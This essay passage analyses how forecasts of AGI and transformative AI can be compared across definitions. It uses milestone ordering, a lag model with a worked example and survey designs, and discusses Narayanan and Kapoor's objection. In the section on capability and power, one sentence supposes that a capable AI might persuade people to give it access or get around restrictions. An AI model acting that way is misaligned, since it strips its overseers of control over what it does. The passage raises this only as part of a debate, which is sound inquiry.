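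Kuhn's problem does arise on a smaller scale. Pascual Restrepo defines "essential" work in terms of his model of growth, so an engineer couldn't identify it just by watching people do their jobs. She would have to learn the model, which is possible but takes time. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that until people notice they need a translation and complete it, they face "effective incommensurability", which has the same practical effects as real incommensurability. His concept describes many arguments about AGI forecasts better than Kuhn's stronger claim does.

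### Milestones in a fixed order

Logic provides the simplest bridge. If anything that meets definition B must already meet definition A, then A can't come later than B. For every date *t*,

P(A by *t*) ≥ P(B by *t*)

where P stands for probability. Someone who sees a 30% chance of world growth reaching 20% a year by 2050 must therefore see at least a 30% chance of it reaching 10% by then.

| If this has happened | must this have happened too? | Answer | Reason |
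| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World growth of 20% a year | World growth of 10% a year | Yes | 20% is more than 10% |
| Expert AGI on Google DeepMind's levels | Competent AGI | Yes | The 90th percentile is above the 50th |
| HLMI in Grace's surveys | AGI under OpenAI's charter | Very nearly | "Every task" includes most valuable work, but "highly autonomous" could demand something extra |
| HLMI in Grace's surveys | TAI under Karnofsky's detailed definition | Yes | One way to meet it is to do most of the paid work of 2016 |
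| Metaculus's general AI | Metaculus's weakly general AI | No | A machine could build the model car and fail at *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| HLMI in Grace's surveys | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | HLMI doesn't have to be on sale |
| AGI under OpenAI's charter | World growth of 10% a year | No | Employers might not use it |
| World growth of 10% a year | AGI under OpenAI's charter | No | Specialised systems might be enough |

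The link between HLMI and Karnofsky's detailed definition of TAI is the most useful because it connects the two families of definitions. To be consistent, the AI researchers who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 must give TAI under this definition at least a 50% chance by the same year, also assuming that science continues undisturbed. Their forecast implies nothing about TAI under his looser definition, which requires society to have actually changed.

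The ordering rule gives a minimum probability for the easier milestone, but not how much more likely it is than the harder one. If someone gives the harder milestone a 35% chance by 2040, their chance for the easier one could be anything from 35% to 100%. The rule also applies only within one set of beliefs, so the HLMI–FAOL gap between two groups of researchers is a reason to suspect inconsistency but doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent.

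### A delay between AGI and its effects

For milestones that logic can't order, a forecaster can estimate how far apart they will be:

date of TAI = date of AGI + lag

Because both the date and the lag are uncertain, she has to work through the combinations. The chance of TAI by year *t* is the sum, over every year *a* in which AGI might arrive, of

P(AGI arrives in *a*) × P(the lag is at most *t* − *a*, given that AGI arrives in *a*)

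The last part lets the lag depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI came early, there might be too few chips, and firms might not be ready to use it. If it came ten years later, firms would have had a decade of practice with weaker AI, so the lag might be shorter.

Suppose an imaginary forecaster, Ana, believes the following:

| AGI arrives | Chance | TAI 5 years later | TAI 15 years later | TAI after 2060 or never |
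| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In 2030 | 40% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| In 2040 | 40% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After 2060 or never | 20% | – | – | 100% |

Her chance of TAI by 2035 is 10% (40% × 25%). Her chance by 2045 is 50%, because it also includes AGI in 2030 with the longer lag (40% × 50% = 20%) and AGI in 2040 with the shorter lag (another 20%). By 2055 the chance is 60%.

Medians don't generally add up, so adding a typical delay to a published median for AGI isn't a reliable way to get a median for TAI. Ana's median date for AGI is 2040, and her median lag from AGI to TAI, if AGI arrives by 2040, is 15 years. Adding the two gives 2055, but her chance of TAI already reaches 50% in 2045.

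The assumption about readiness matters as much as the AGI forecast. If Ana thought firms would be no better prepared in 2040 than in 2030, she would use the lags in the first row for both dates. Her AGI forecast would stay the same, but her chance of TAI by 2045 would drop to 40%, and she wouldn't reach 50% until 2055.

Two people can also agree on when TAI will arrive while disagreeing about when AGI will. If Ana expects AGI in 2030 and TAI 15 years later, and Ben expects AGI in 2043 and TAI two years later, they both expect TAI in 2045. But if AGI did arrive in 2030, Ana would keep her TAI date and Ben would have to move his to 2032. Conversely, if two people both expect AGI in 2035, one might expect TAI in 2038 because they think firms will adopt AGI almost at once, and the other might expect it in 2075 because they think adoption will take 40 years.

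### AGI without transformation, and transformation without AGI

Cost, regulation and slow adoption could all keep AGI from transforming society, but they would affect the lag between AGI and that transformation differently. An AGI that cost $500 an hour to run might replace some lawyers but no cashiers. Computing has usually become cheaper, so that obstacle would probably shrink each year. A law requiring a human doctor or judge could last indefinitely, so a forecaster who expects such laws should assign a higher probability to AGI never transforming society, as well as adding a few years to the lag. Slow adoption falls in between, since firms eventually reorganise, but often only when competitors force them to.

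Transformation without AGI is harder to fit into the model, because the lag would be negative if AGI came later and undefined if it never came. The engineer Eric Drexler described such a route in 2019. He expected AI development to become increasingly automated, producing a wide range of specialised AI services. Together, he thought, these services could do almost anything people wanted, including building new services, without any one of them being a general agent with its own long-term goals.

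Whether Drexler's world would contain AGI depends on the definition. A large enough collection of services could qualify under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but not under Metaculus's definition, which requires a single system. Drexler presented the whole collection as a form of general intelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to take transformation without AGI seriously. They put the chance of a "technology of the millennium" at 35% and the chance of recognised AGI at roughly 20%. Even if every AGI scenario were also a transformed one, about 15 percentage points would remain for transformation without AGI.

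Ana could account for this by adding a second route to TAI. If specialised systems had a 20% chance of transforming society by 2045, independently of AGI, her total would rise from 50% to

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 60%

The routes probably aren't independent, since cheaper chips and better training methods would help both. The true increase would then be smaller.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AGI as a milestone

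The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can learn very little from an AGI date. In their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb worked, and it changed the world almost immediately. By contrast, they think no level of AI ability has special significance and that reaching one would have no immediate effect.

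Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because people had to design useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws. They expect the same for AI. They note that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged under 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it continued.

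They also separate capability from power. Capability is what an AI can do when someone sets it a task, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. On this view, a system could be capable of medical research but unable to replace a medical researcher, because society wouldn't let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that it will be clear only in retrospect whether an AI was AGI, in the sense of having the effects people expect from AGI.

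Their claim that a declaration of AGI would have "no implications for businesses" was too strong when they made it, because a declaration by OpenAI's board could have stripped Microsoft of valuable rights. They could fairly reply that this effect came from a contract and not from the technology, and the companies have since removed that effect.

The history of electricity is also an imperfect guide to how quickly AI will be adopted. Electricity needed new wiring and often new factory buildings, whereas a firm that already does its work on computers can start using a new model the same day. If the model could also do the work of consultants and trainers, it could speed up its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, and Satya Nadella's expectation that deployment will be a "real challenge" supports their view. But slow adoption could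 mean a lag of five years or forty, and the history of electricity doesn't show which is more likely for AI.

A third reply is that some thresholds may matter more than others. In the simple economic model described earlier, automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. A definition of AGI that required AI to do *every* task would therefore mark a point near which the economic effects could rise steeply, whereas OpenAI's definition, which requires only "most", would not. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about definitions with an arbitrary cut-off than about those that require full substitution for human workers.

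The distinction between capability and power is useful, but people may keep less control over an AI's power than the essay suggests. A sufficiently capable system might persuade people to give it access or find a way around restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say they answer this objection in a longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues in part that firms have commercial reasons to keep AI under supervision.

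In terms of the delay model, their essay claims that learning the date of AGI should barely change anyone's forecast of TAI. Ana would raise her chance of TAI by 2045 to 75% if she learned that AGI would arrive in 2030, and lower it to zero if she learned that it wouldn't come before 2060. For someone who gave TAI the same chance in both cases, an AGI forecast really would be no use in forecasting TAI. But that person would be disagreeing with Ana about how economies work, which doesn't show that forecasts can't be translated between the two definitions.

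Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They think it could cause some sudden effects and want early-warning systems for it. But they point out that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each occur without the other, so an AGI date is a poor substitute for monitoring self-improvement directly.

### Asking experts for the missing link

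A survey can measure the lag between two milestones by asking respondents to assume that the first has already happened. In 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how likely machines were to go from their version of HLMI to greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years.

AI Impacts' 2022 survey asked AI researchers about something closer to TAI. It asked how likely global technological progress was to become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, assuming HLMI existed. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after 16 years. The typical researcher therefore thought HLMI would probably lead to much faster progress, but not immediately.

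The 2022 question still only partly connects HLMI forecasts to TAI forecasts. Technological progress isn't the same as economic growth or employment, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how inventions affect either. Economists forecast growth rates in the long-run growth survey that Tom Davidson discussed, but that survey didn't mention AI. Even together, the two surveys don't show how fast either group would expect the economy to grow if HLMI existed.

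Separate forecasts of AGI and transformation don't establish how likely transformation is if AGI arrives, even when the same people make both. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are about 20% for AGI and 35% for a technology of the millennium. Given those figures, the probability of transformation if AGI arrives could be anything from zero, if none of the AGI scenarios include transformation, to 100%, if all of them do.

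The most informative design puts the same conditional questions to economists and AI specialists, and also asks both how likely the condition is. Suppose an economist and an AI researcher both expect growth of 4% a year:

| | Chance of the stated level of AI | Growth if it arrives | Growth if it doesn't | Expected growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economist | 20% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| AI researcher | 80% | 4.5% | 2% | 4% |

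The economist and the researcher give the same headline forecast but disagree about both the technology and the economics. The economist thinks this AI is unlikely but would have enormous effects, and the researcher thinks the reverse. If they gave the two answers separately, each could ask for evidence about the part the other knows best.

Such a survey also needs an exact description of the level of AI. If respondents were told only to "suppose AGI exists", the economist might imagine machines that can do all work and the researcher might imagine a good office assistant. Their growth forecasts would then differ for the same reason their AGI dates do. Jones and colleagues avoid this in their economic model by stating what share of cognitive work AI does in each scenario, and a survey could use the same kind of description.

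### Judgements that no conversion removes

Some disagreements would remain after every forecast had been converted. Suppose paid work takes up 60% of a country's working hours, and unpaid work, such as raising children and caring for relatives, takes up the other 40%. If AI becomes better than people at 70% of the paid work and none of the unpaid work, it is better than people at "most" work if only paid work counts, but at just 42% (70% of 60%) if all work counts.

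Both figures are correct, and anyone can calculate one from the other. But no fact about AI determines whether unpaid care should count. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" may exclude it, which makes sense for a company that sells to employers. A government concerned with how people spend their lives could reasonably include it.

Choosing the abilities in an AGI score and their weights, such as a tenth for hearing or a hundredth for planning, is also partly a judgement about what matters. Psychologists can discover which abilities tend to go together, and economists can estimate which ones employers pay for, but neither result determines how much an ability should count towards being "general".

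Kuhn also thought that scientists who share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope could still choose different theories because they weigh those values differently. Philosophers call this "methodological" incommensurability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it allows for rational disagreement between people who understand each other. Similarly, two people who weigh abilities differently can understand each other's definitions and still refuse to use them.

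Value judgements don't prevent comparison as long as forecasters state how much weight they give to each kind of work. A forecaster could give one date for AI that does most paid work and another for AI that does most work of any kind, and readers could use whichever they cared about. If a forecaster publishes only one date for "AGI", readers may wrongly assume that it reflects their own priorities.

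### Replacing the terms with narrower milestones

Forecasters could stop using "AGI" and "TAI" and predict narrower events instead. They could estimate when AI will complete month-long software projects (which METR's time horizons might measure), when AI research will need hardly any human work, when half of the tasks people were paid to do in 2016 will be cheaper to automate than to pay people for, and when world economic growth will reach 10%. Each event would have its own evidence, and an economist and an engineer could disagree about one without having to argue about the rest.

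Kitcher's account of scientific language gives some support to this approach. He thought that scientists try to use words as others do, to pick out real kinds of things, and to refer to something they can specify, and that these aims can conflict. In a young field, he argued, researchers sometimes do best to specify exactly what they mean, even if the category later turns out to be artificial, because exact definitions help them collect the data they need to form better concepts. "80% success at eight-hour software tasks" is a milestone of this kind. Eight hours is not meant as a natural boundary, but the milestone is specific enough for forecasters to check whether their predictions were right.

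Forecasts of narrow milestones don't determine a forecast of broad ability. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten abilities an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2035. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, the chance of having all ten is also 80%. If they are independent, it is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The ten separate forecasts are the same in both cases, so someone interested in broad ability still has to ask about the combination, and will need a name for it.

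Companies could also train AI to pass the narrower tests without making it more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to benchmark-based definitions of AGI, and it applies at least as strongly to a list of published targets.

Changing the vocabulary can also make people stop asking a question. Historians of science use the term "Kuhn loss" for questions that scientists stop asking when they adopt a new theory, as happened for a long time after Newton with the cause of gravitational attraction. If forecasters tracked only coding, research and growth, they might pay less attention to whether one system could learn nearly anything a person can, which was what Goertzel and Legg had in mind when they promoted the term AGI.

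In forecasts, the term TAI would be easier to give up than AGI. A forecaster who means growth of 20% a year can say so, and statistical offices already publish the figures needed to check her forecast. If she means a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution but doesn't expect it to show up in growth, she has to say what other evidence would show it. AGI has no equally good substitute, because any replacement would still need a list of abilities, a group of people to compare the AI with and a threshold. Stating the definition alongside each AGI date, much as Brand and Jax proposed for "resilience", is therefore probably more practical than dropping the term.
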